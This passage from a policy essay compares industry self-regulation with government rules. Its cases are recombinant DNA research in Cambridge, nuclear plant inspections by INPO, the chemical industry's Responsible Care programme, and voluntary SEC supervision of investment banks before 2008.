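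The board reported in January 1977 that the research could go ahead under NIH's guidelines with some additions, and the council agreed the following month. The ordinance banned P4 work, required researchers to follow the guidelines strictly and created a city committee to oversee the universities' own committees. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that it forbade research that NIH allowed. Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space elsewhere until their laboratory was ready.

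Cambridge went from a newspaper article to an enforceable law in about eight months, though few of its councillors knew anything about the subject. It moved this quickly partly because NIH's scientists had already done the technical work, so the city could require compliance with their guidelines and add a few conditions of its own.

### Why the federal bills failed

Congress tried to do something similar for the whole country. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have set up a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Six of the eleven commissioners would have been non-biologists, as Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. The main House bill would have extended NIH's guidelines to all recombinant DNA research and put the health secretary in charge.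 The Senate bill got through committee in 1977 and the House bill in 1978, but neither reached the floor.

One obstacle was federal preemption. *Red Tape and DNA*, a June 1978 report by Chira, describes intensive lobbying by Harvard for a clause that would override stricter local rules such as Cambridge's. The House bill contained such a clause, but Kennedy wanted to let cities set stricter rules than the federal government's, and many senators disagreed with him. Kennedy also asked the health secretary to impose the guidelines on everyone under an existing public health law, but the department's lawyers warned that this might exceed the secretary's powers.

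The scientists' change of mind probably did more damage to the bills. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, noted the irony that the bills were advancing just as several of the people who had raised the alarm were deciding the work was safe. They now lobbied against the strictest provisions. By late 1977 experts on infectious disease largely agreed that a bit of foreign DNA could not turn the weakened K-12 strain into a dangerous germ. Legislators had relied on the biologists' warnings about the risk, so they had little reason to reject their later assessment that it was small.

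This is closer to the pacing problem than anything in the steamboat case, because knowledge changed while Congress was debating. But the drafting was not especially slow, since committees had finished work on both bills within four years of the 1974 letter. A milder bill in 1980, which would have required people not covered by the guidelines to tell the government what they were doing, also failed.

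### Relaxing the rules

NIH published proposed revisions to its guidelines in September 1977 and put the final version into effect in December 1978. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, told Chira that NIH was weakening the guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever", and that its director had wanted the changes approved before any law took effect. An NIH spokesman denied a political motive and said the proposals were older than the current bills. If King was right, the prospect of a law encouraged a public agency to loosen its rules.

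King had a point about the evidence, because NIH did not propose a plan for assessing the risks until April 1979, after the first relaxation of the rules. But there were scientific grounds for relaxing them. Besides the findings about K-12, biologists had discovered introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt the genes of higher organisms and that bacteria cannot process. A natural animal gene was therefore unlikely to work properly in a bacterium. In 1981 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found the early fears largely unfounded, though it still saw some risk in the techniques, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*.

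The 1978 guidelines put more non-biologists on the committee and let it consider changes after 30 days' public notice. NIH reissued the guidelines four times between January 1980 and April 1982. In July 1981 it exempted research with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. Baltimore and a colleague, Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties, but in February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

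The rules changed quickly only after NIH had a procedure for changing them. The first revision had taken fifteen months from proposal to taking effect. Congress would have struggled to amend a detailed statute four times in just over two years, but it could have left the details to an agency.

### How far this was self-regulation

Scientists restrained their research on their own authority only from July 1974 until NIH adopted the Asilomar recommendations the next year. Universities then came under co-regulation, in which biologists wrote most of the rules and NIH approved them and made them a condition of its funding. Few industries depend on a single public funder in this way.

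The scientists also chose a question they were equipped to answer. Baltimore opened Asilomar by excluding the genetic engineering of humans and the military use of gene splicing. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research, but did not. The narrow agenda helped 150 people agree in less than four days, but it left the harder political questions to others. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, pair Asilomar with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that came into force a month later. In 1982 NIH's committee relied on that treaty when it declined to add a ban on weapons work to the guidelines.

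Commercial pressure was weak, though not absent, during the pause, when nobody had yet put the technique to practical use. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, both of whom had signed the letter asking colleagues to hold back. Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the safety discussion. The known breach at San Francisco came in 1977, once laboratories were racing to make a valuable product.

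Scheffler's history describes how companies responded to binding rules. In 1980 Biogen, a new biotechnology firm, wanted a laboratory near Harvard and MIT. Cambridge had accidentally repealed its 1977 rules, and Biogen worked with the city to restore them and extend them to manufacturing. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a yearly review of its permit, which might have left it with an expensive plant it could not use. Another firm, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no ordinance. Frightened residents turned out in large numbers, the city refused a permit, and the firm eventually settled in Cambridge.

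Scheffler takes this as evidence that local regulation helped the industry grow. But two firms are a small sample, and both had strong reasons to stay nearby because their founders were at Harvard or MIT. In California, Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid demands for regulation. Still, Massachusetts communities kept passing local rules, and ninety had them by 2024. The councillor who introduced Boston's 1981 draft argued for a law in its preamble on the ground that advances in the technology "have far surpassed the ability of government to enact legislative safeguards".

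## Nuclear power and chemicals after Three Mile Island and Bhopal

American nuclear utilities and chemical manufacturers organised their self-regulation after disasters, unlike the biologists, who limited recombinant DNA research before it had hurt anyone. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of a reactor core melted. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

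The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and the chemical manufacturers launched their Responsible Care programme in 1989. Both industries already had public regulators, so companies were adding their own rules to existing law. INPO has a good reputation among researchers, while Responsible Care, which economists have been able to test much more thoroughly, has a mixed one.

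### Inspections and grades at INPO

In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made a similar mistake before correcting it. The lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. After 1979 the utilities also understood that an accident at one company could turn the public against every reactor in the country. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known history of INPO, takes its title from this shared risk.

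INPO sends inspection teams of about 20 people to nuclear sites, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. Afterwards the inspectors tell the company's senior executives what they found, and INPO gives the plant a grade. In the 1980s the grades ran from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The public does not see the grades, but INPO reports every plant's grade to the heads of the utilities at a conference.

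Chief executives must attend that meeting (Claims Journal, 2010). Michael Morris, whose company ran the Cook nuclear station in Michigan and dozens of other power plants, admitted that he kept a closer eye on Cook's two reactors than on two of the company's coal-fired units. An executive who has to face his peers over a bad grade has reason to find out about problems early.

A bad grade can also cost a company money, because the industry's collective insurer considers the grade when setting a reactor's premiums, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO has no legal power to close a plant, and its board consists entirely of nuclear utility executives. But in its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants, or delay starting them, until they had dealt with particular safety problems.

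The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can order a plant to close. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that INPO had twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Utilities could argue frankly with INPO in private, knowing that a much more public dispute with the NRC might follow.

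### The Peach Bottom shutdown

Philadelphia Electric's two-reactor station at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania, tested this arrangement. The record is unusually full because Austin (1988), writing for the company, sent the NRC a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to a committee of the company's directors.

INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. They returned ahead of schedule a year later and gave the plant a grade of 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986, after operators mishandled the control rods that regulate a reactor's power, he went to Philadelphia to raise concerns in private. In June the NRC fined the company and criticised its management. In October INPO's inspectors found some improvement and improved the plant's grade from 5 to 4.

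On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the station to shut down because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's own investigators heard allegations that essentially every control-room operator had slept or been inattentive at some time in the preceding months. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Even then, the executives blamed the plant and its operators. INPO told the directors' committee in August 1987 that the company's basic approach to managing nuclear power had not changed. The NRC's commissioners also refused to accept that the fault lay mainly at the plant. In September INPO put the grade back to 5. The chief executive responded at an October meeting by asking, in effect, why INPO was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

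In January 1988 Pate bypassed the executives and wrote to the directors. Two months later Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) announced that its chief executive, James Everett, would retire, and appointed a new president and a new head of nuclear operations. The NRC let the station restart in 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had ever imposed.

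INPO spotted the decline 27 months before the shutdown and correctly traced it to the company's management. But grades, private meetings and letters did not fix it, because peer pressure works only on an executive who cares what other executives think. The NRC, too, had known of serious problems for at least nine months, but it left the reactors running until it heard about the sleeping. The combination of the two bodies' actions seems to have worked, because the NRC's order made delay extremely expensive and INPO told the directors that replacing a few operators would not be enough.

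Rees judged self-regulation in the industry a surprising success, and one bad plant does not refute that, because plants that improved quietly after a poor grade leave no comparable record. But INPO's contribution is hard to measure. The NRC changed its own rules after Three Mile Island, and every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. INPO's inspections also missed serious damage at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. The NRC had not caught it either.

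### Responsible Care and its missing checks

Congress reacted to Bhopal faster than the chemical industry did. In October 1986 it required factories to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals every year, and these reports were published in what became the Toxics Release Inventory. Accident rules took longer. A federal workplace standard for hazardous chemical processes came in 1992, and factories had until June 1999 to file the accident-prevention plans that Congress had called for in 1990. Responsible Care therefore came after the law on disclosing pollution but before some of the law on accidents.

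The chemical industry needed to repair its reputation. In its own polls, the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, covering pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, care of products after sale, and relations with neighbours.

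The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no level of performance. For example, a company had to work towards continually reducing its waste, but it chose its own target. King and Lenox observed that a company could meet this requirement by phasing out a solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody from outside had to check it.

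The association said it would expel persistent offenders, but by 2000 it had expelled nobody for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was part of the reason, since it often limits how rivals can punish one another under a joint agreement.

A scheme like this may attract careless companies, because they gain most from membership when outsiders cannot tell them from careful ones. Economists call this adverse selection. Members may also do less than they promised because nobody is checking, which is called moral hazard. Lenox (2004) pointed out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others.

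King and Lenox found that companies polluting more than expected for their size and line of business were more likely to belong to the programme, as were companies in the dirtier branches of the industry. Large companies and well-known ones also joined more often. King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which names and brands they recognised. This is what one would expect if poor performers were joining to deflect criticism, but the data don't show why companies joined. Dirty companies also had the most to learn from the programme's workshops, and members may have reported their emissions more honestly.

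### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox used the federal inventory to follow 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its workforce and branch of the industry. They then scored each plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. If Responsible Care worked, members' scores should have improved faster than other companies'.

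Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly changes, but statistically significant. A second comparison used total emissions and allowed for size and other characteristics. Non-members' yearly rate of reduction improved by about 11 percentage points between 1987–1989 and 1990–1996, while members' rate improved by less than 2 points.

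Companies chose whether to join the programme, so simple comparisons of members with non-members can mislead. If companies that expected trouble with their pollution joined to get help, their slow progress would look like the programme's fault. King and Lenox therefore also used fixed effects, a method that in practice compares each company with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes any permanent difference between companies. Members still did worse on this test, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. The estimate rested on little data, because only companies that joined or left during the period could affect it, and membership in the sample grew only from 130 to 160.

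Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and used instrumental variables to address the problem. An instrumental variable here is something that makes a company more likely to join Responsible Care but affects pollution at the plant under study only through that decision. Their working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If regulators force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper because Dow has to make some of the cuts anyway. But the New Jersey rules do not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana changes when their sister plants give the company such a reason to join, the programme is the likely cause.

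Companies with only one plant have no sister plants, so for them the economists relied on whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant in the study was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so membership offset about four years of cuts. This is surprising because the programme had a pollution-prevention code. The estimate assumes that sister plants do not influence one another. If Dow paid for the work in New Jersey by postponing work in Louisiana, pollution in Louisiana would rise and the study would wrongly attribute the increase to Responsible Care. The economists ran statistical checks on their instruments, but such checks can't rule this out. It is safer to conclude that Responsible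 Care did not speed up its members' pollution cuts than that it increased their pollution.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years King and Lenox studied. King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care might have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. The publication of the federal figures is at least as plausible an explanation.

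### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists got a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) looked at 2,963 plants over the same years and counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

Their instrument was the share of a company's toxic releases that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law already required companies to control these, so a company with a high share could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. The control equipment burns or absorbs fumes before they leave the plant and does little to stop a tank from exploding, so the share should not affect accidents directly. These are the figures from their slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*:

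| | Accidents per 100 plants per year |
|---|---|
| Non-members, recorded | 1.12 |
| Members, recorded | 1.59 |
| Members, estimated by the model | 1.32 |
| Members, estimated by the model had they not joined | 4.31 |

Members had more accidents than non-members. In the model, this is because members' plants were more dangerous to begin with, and joining prevented an estimated 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. The full figure is right only if members' plants would otherwise have had almost four times as many accidents as non-members' plants. The estimate is also significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard.

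The economists also matched members with non-members that were similar on measured characteristics, and found a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. This estimate may be too low if members' plants were more dangerous in ways that nobody measured, because matching cannot correct for such differences. Both methods suggest that Responsible Care prevented some accidents, but the true number could be far from either estimate.

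Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that Responsible Care reduced accidents but not pollution because preventing accidents mainly requires senior managers' attention. The programme encouraged that attention through the signed reports, self-audits and regional meetings where chief executives pressed laggards to comply. Workers also have an obvious interest in cooperating, and the company saves on liability and insurance. Cutting pollution, by contrast, often means buying new equipment, and the law left several of the chemicals in the inventory unregulated, so a company might get nothing back for the money.

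### Outside certification

By 2002 the trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, was changing the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry answered Lenox's criticisms by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that every member needed independent certification from 2005. A federal government report partly credited King and Lenox's research with improving the programme, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

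The studies of pollution and accidents described above all end before 2005, so they don't measure how well the certified programme works. They do cover the first dozen years, when the public had only members' word that they were following the code. The programme took 16 years to make outside checks compulsory for every member, longer than the federal accident-prevention rules took to reach factories after Bhopal, even though industry codes are supposed to adapt faster than statutes.

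The programme did protect members' reputations. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after Bhopal an accident at one chemical company did more harm to others, and that this spillover shrank once Responsible Care began. Investors and the public may have been right to react less if members were becoming safer. But King and Lenox warned that a trade association can also protect its members by changing what people think of pollution without reducing it.

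### Companies that promise to police themselves

The legal scholar Jodi Short and the management scholar Michael Toffel studied what happens to such promises across many industries. Their 2010 article, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, covers American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered reduced penalties to companies that looked for, reported and corrected their own violations. Companies that accepted were in effect promising to police themselves, and the article examines whether they complied better afterward.

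Companies were more likely to keep the promise when inspectors watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to keep it when they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with poor compliance records were also less likely to follow through, which weakens the case that self-regulation will reform the worst offenders.

The finding about threats does not fit well with the economists' model, in which companies restrain themselves to forestall a law. Short and Toffel think coercion can undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. Alternatively, companies that promise only when threatened may never have been very willing. In either case, steady inspection appears to do more good than a single warning. Peach Bottom only partly supports this, because INPO and the NRC were both watching the station closely and its executives still resisted until the shutdown.

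### Why INPO did better

INPO sent inspectors into plants, whereas Responsible Care originally let companies assess their own compliance. Other chief executives and the insurer learned of a bad INPO grade, and INPO had the backing of an agency that could close the plant. A chemical company that neglected its codes might face some embarrassment and be offered help. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who know enough to judge a company and do not belong to the trade association. Short and Toffel's findings on inspection are consistent with that conclusion.

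The national commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion gave this view some official support. It wrote in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) that offshore companies would not reduce risk adequately without effective government oversight. It also thought that oversight alone was not enough, and presented INPO as a model for a self-policing body in the oil industry.

But nuclear power differed from chemicals in ways that had little to do with INPO's design. A few dozen utilities can watch one another more easily than some 1,500 chemical companies can. In the 1980s most utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices set by state regulators, so a utility that spent heavily on safety did not lose customers to a cheaper rival and could often recover the cost from its customers. Because most utilities did not compete with one another, they could also share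 safety lessons. Chemical and oil companies do compete, which makes it harder for them to spend heavily on safety or share what they learn.

The utilities also had more to gain from doing what INPO asked, because a badly run reactor breaks down and earns nothing while it is shut. Responsible Care had no outside inspectors and no real penalties for either accidents or pollution, yet it seems to have reduced accidents, which members could save money by preventing. Part of INPO's success may likewise come from asking utilities for something already in their interest. Inspectors and penalties matter more where restraint costs a company money it will not get back, as it did with toxic emissions.

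## Derivatives and the voluntary supervision of investment banks, 1998 to 2008

Nuclear and chemical companies regulated themselves in addition to following existing law. American finance before the 2008 crisis relied more on companies' own caution. In 2000 Congress stopped regulators from supervising most privately traded derivatives. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the share and bond markets, supervised five large investment banks, but only because they had volunteered.

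### How a derivative works

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or the price of oil. It is "over-the-counter" if two parties agree on it privately instead of trading it on a regulated exchange.

A company that has borrowed $10 million at an interest rate that changes every year can use an interest-rate swap to make its costs predictable. It agrees to pay a bank 5% of $10 million each year, and the bank agrees to pay the company the going rate on the same sum. If the going rate is 6%, the bank owes $600,000 and the company owes $500,000, so the bank pays the difference of $100,000. If the rate is 4%, the company pays the bank $100,000. The $10 million is the swap's notional value, which neither side pays the other.

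A credit default swap is more like insurance. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller compensates the buyer if a named borrower defaults. The seller could owe almost the whole notional value. The buyer does not have to own any of the borrower's debt, so the swaps on a company's bonds can total far more than the bonds.

### Brooksley Born's questions

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American futures exchanges. In 1993 it exempted most swaps from all its rules except those against fraud and manipulation. By 1998 the swaps market was much larger, and the agency's head, Brooksley Born, wanted to know whether the exemption still made sense.

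The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) was a concept release, a request for public comments that comes before any proposed rule. Its 75 questions included whether dealers should hold minimum capital, keep records and report their trades. Five of the questions were about self-regulation. Six investment firms had set up a voluntary scheme in 1995, under which the CFTC received quarterly figures on their 20 largest exposures, without names. The figures covered only five of the six firms. Congress's auditors had identified 360 large losses by users of derivatives, 209 of which involved concerns about dealers' sales practices. The auditors recommended that regulators find a way to check whether the six firms followed their own sales standards.

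In an immediate response on 7 May 1998, the Treasury's Office of Public Affairs (1998) issued a joint statement by Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the SEC. They said they had "grave concerns" about the release and were ready to seek legislation.

Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt objected mainly on legal grounds. Futures generally had to trade on an exchange, so if a court decided that a swap was a future, the losing side might be able to avoid paying. They feared that even asking the question would cast doubt on existing contracts. The CFTC had tried to prevent this by stating that its exemptions remained in force and that any new restrictions would apply only to later deals. Congress could also have removed the doubt with a short law confirming that existing swaps were valid. The Treasury's draft bill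 went further and would have stopped the CFTC from acting, as Born (1998) complained to a Senate committee that July in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*. Dealers had a lot of money at stake, with trading revenue that CFTC testimony put at a record $2.35 billion for the first quarter of 1998.

In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York persuaded 14 banks to put $3.6 billion into it. A month later Congress nevertheless barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps until the following March. Born left office in June 1999. That November the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC, under its new chairman, jointly recommended leaving swaps between large or professional parties unregulated.

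Congress agreed in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. An earlier version had passed the House by 377 to 4. The act removed most such swaps from the CFTC's jurisdiction and left the SEC with little more than the power to pursue fraud. It also overrode state gambling laws that might have made some swaps void. Congress thus preempted state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

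A regulator raised the question of regulating derivatives early, and within three years Congress had passed a law against it, so the lack of regulation was not a case of legislators failing to keep up. Christopher Cox, then chairman of the SEC, told a congressional committee in October 2008 that credit default swaps had been too small a part of the market to notice in 1999. Legislators wrote the 2000 act for the market they knew, and it went out of date as that market changed. People usually warn that premature regulation will go out of date, but the warning applies just as well to a premature promise not to regulate.

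### The size of the market

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, began publishing regular figures on the market in 1998. The June 2008 figures below come from its *Regular OTC Derivatives Market Statistics* (2008), the December 2008 figures from a later BIS report, and the most recent from its *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025).

| Date | Notional value ($ trillion) | Gross market value ($ trillion) | Market value as a share of notional |
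|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | 72 | 2.6 | 3.6% |
| June 2008 | 684 | 20.4 | 3.0% |
| December 2008 | 592 | 33.9 | 5.7% |
| June 2025 | 846 | 21.8 | 2.6% |

Notional value grew more than ninefold in the ten years after Born's release. It greatly overstates the money at risk, because in most contracts the parties exchange only a small fraction of it. Dealers also hold many contracts that cancel one another out, and each one adds to the notional total. Gross market value, the cost of replacing every contract at current prices, is a better guide to risk. In the second half of 2008 notional value fell, but interest rates and prices moved so sharply that gross market value rose by two-thirds. According to the BIS, $5.0 trillion of exposure remained at the end of that year after the parties had set off what they owed each other.

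Even that was a large sum, and nobody knew who would bear the losses. Cox told the committee that companies could not see who was exposed to credit default swaps, which made it very hard to judge whether a trading partner was safe.

### Five banks volunteer

The banks at the centre of this market were also hard to supervise because no agency had legal authority over their parent companies. The SEC regulated their broker-dealers, the subsidiaries that traded shares and bonds for customers. In 2004 it created the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme to fill the gap, and Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley joined.

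The fullest account of how it worked is the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), an audit that a senator requested after Bear Stearns collapsed. Each bank agreed to:

- let the SEC examine the parent company and any affiliate that had no main regulator of its own;
- run a documented system for controlling risk across the whole group;
- keep capital of at least 10% of its assets, after weighting them for risk under the international Basel standards;
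- hold enough cash and easily sold assets to last a year without unsecured loans;
- report regularly on its finances, and warn the SEC if its capital was running low.

In return, the bank's broker-dealer could calculate its required capital with the bank's own mathematical models, which was more favourable than the SEC's standard formula. The banks also needed a supervisor because a European Union directive threatened significant restrictions on American firms there unless a regulator at home oversaw the whole group. The regulatory threat that brought the banks into the programme therefore came largely from abroad, and they could avoid it by having a supervisor, even a lenient one.

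The SEC ran the programme with about 25 people, for banks with combined assets of more than $4 trillion. A team of three monitored each bank, mainly by holding meetings and reading its reports, whereas INPO sent about 20 inspectors to a single nuclear site. The SEC admitted four of the five banks before it had finished inspecting them, and any of the five could leave the programme at any time.

### Bear Stearns keeps the rules and fails

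Bear Stearns had bet heavily on securities backed by home loans. In June 2007 two hedge funds it managed collapsed because of losses on subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit. In the week of 10 March 2008, rumours spread that the bank was short of cash, and lenders refused to renew even loans backed by good collateral. By 16 March it had agreed to sell itself to JP Morgan, with financing from the Federal Reserve.

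Bear Stearns met the programme's capital and liquidity requirements throughout, according to its own figures, which the auditors did not recalculate. Its assets were about 33 times its equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first, so a fall of roughly 3% in their value would have wiped out the shareholders. The firm could still pass the 10% capital test because the Basel formula counts assets that look safe at only a fraction of their value. The programme had no separate limit on leverage, the ratio of assets to equity.

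The liquidity rule did not help either. It required Bear Stearns to hold $5 billion in liquid assets, and the bank had $21 billion in early March. But the SEC had assumed that a bank in trouble could always borrow against good collateral, and that a crisis would unfold over a year. Since 2006, Bear Stearns had been planning with a more realistic test, which covered 60 days and counted only its existing credit lines.

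SEC staff had noticed many of the dangers. They knew that the bank's mortgage holdings had exceeded its internal limits, that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, and that those managers sat close enough to the traders to cast doubt on their independence. The staff did not make the bank cut its mortgage holdings or its leverage. The auditors' expert, the finance professor Albert Kyle, found no evidence that the staff had pressed the bank to raise more capital before March 2008. They behaved as if they had no mandate to do so while the bank's capital ratio stayed above 10%.

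The division that ran the programme called the audit flawed and inaccurate, though it accepted 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it. The auditors did not try to establish why Bear Stearns failed. Cox blamed a sudden loss of confidence in a well-capitalised bank. A former director of the division blamed too little capital and too few limits on debt. These explanations are compatible, since lenders have more reason to panic about a bank with little capital.

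### Cox ends the programme

By late September 2008 the SEC had no investment banks left to supervise under the programme. Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell itself to Bank of America, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Cox closed the programme on 26 September. In the SEC's *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he wrote that "voluntary regulation does not work" and argued that the banks' freedom to withdraw had weakened the SEC's mandate.

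Cox was probably right that the banks' freedom to leave made the staff timid, but no bank left, and one that did would have lost the lighter capital rule and its standing in Europe. Bear Stearns would still have passed the same 10% test in a compulsory programme. Cox told Congress a month later that the Basel standards had also proved insufficient for commercial banks, whose supervision was never voluntary. Blaming the missing legal powers also suited the agency, which had made little use of the influence it had. The case is good evidence that supervision fails when a few people apply a weak standard and hesitate to go beyond it, but weaker evidence about how much of that failure occurred because the programme was voluntary.

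### Did the 2004 rule raise leverage?

According to a popular account, the SEC was more directly to blame because in 2004 it scrapped a limit that had kept the banks' debts below 15 times their capital, and those debts quickly rose to 30 times their capital or more.

The limit applied to the broker-dealers, not to their parent companies, whose leverage is the figure people quote. A broker-dealer could also choose a different test, based on how much its customers owed it, and the large firms had generally done so long before 2004. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2009 that three of the four banks it had earlier examined had assets of at least 28 times their equity at the end of 1998, a higher ratio than at the end of 2006. Economist Andrew Lo's *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (2012) uses the episode as an example of how a mistaken story about the crisis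 came to be accepted as fact.

The critics are right about the rule, but their argument is a weaker defence of the programme. The SEC now monitored the whole group and could see leverage rising in 2007, yet it still set no limit.

The crisis had other large causes, some of which had little to do with investment banks. Cox and Greenspan both traced it to careless subprime lending, which investors around the world financed by buying securities with overgenerous credit ratings. John Snow, a former Treasury secretary, put more weight on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies. The unregulated swaps did the most damage at the insurer AIG, which had sold protection on mortgage securities. Henry Waxman (2008) attributed AIG's near-bankruptcy to speculation in credit default swaps in *Committee Holds Hearing on the Role of Federal Regulators*. Nobody can know whether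 Born's questions would have led to rules that restrained AIG, but after 2000 the CFTC could not write such rules even when the danger grew.

### Greenspan's flaw

For years Greenspan had been the most influential opponent of regulating derivatives. On 23 October 2008 Waxman, who chaired the House oversight committee, read out some of Greenspan's old statements and asked him whether he had been wrong. "Partially", Greenspan replied. He still thought that derivatives on interest rates and currencies worked well, and had second thoughts only about credit default swaps.

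Greenspan's larger admission was that he had been wrong to assume that banks were the best protectors of their own shareholders. He had believed this because their loan officers knew far more about borrowers than any regulator did. He told Waxman that he had "found a flaw" in this view of the world and did not yet fully understand why it had failed. One explanation, which was in his own opening statement, was that lenders sold their mortgages on so quickly that they never expected to bear the losses. They therefore had little reason to check the borrowers, even though they may have had better information than regulators.

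Greenspan also defended regulators by saying that they have to forecast, and that even good forecasters are wrong about 40% of the time. John Tierney, a Democratic congressman, replied by citing a 1994 law that required the Federal Reserve to prohibit abusive practices in refinancing mortgages. He said that the rules it adopted in 2001 covered only high-cost loans and missed about 99% of the subprime market. In this part of the crisis, Congress had legislated in time, but the Federal Reserve barely used the law.

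### What Dodd-Frank made compulsory

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 reversed the main decision of 2000. It required dealers to register and companies to report their swaps to a central database. Standard swaps had to go through a clearing house, a body that stands between the two sides and collects collateral from both, so that one firm's failure is less likely to bring down others. The act also provided that if Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley gave up its banking status, the Federal Reserve would continue to supervise it unless it won an appeal.

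Congress gave the CFTC and the SEC about a year to write most of the rules on swaps. They took much longer:

| Duty | When it took effect |
|---|---|
| Swap dealers register with the CFTC | End of 2012 |
| Common interest-rate and credit swaps go through a clearing house | From March 2013 |
| Many of those swaps trade on a regulated platform | From February 2014 |
| Financial firms post initial collateral on swaps that bypass clearing houses | In stages, September 2016 to September 2022 |
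| Dealers in swaps on a single company's debt or shares register with the SEC | Autumn 2021 |

The products changed little in those years. The agencies had small budgets, dozens of rules to write and foreign regulators to consult, and the industry challenged some of the rules in court. A judge threw out the CFTC's limits on speculative positions in 2012, and the agency did not finish replacing them until 2020. Clearing, one of the subjects Born had raised in May 1998, became compulsory almost fifteen years later.

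## Online privacy in the United States since 1998

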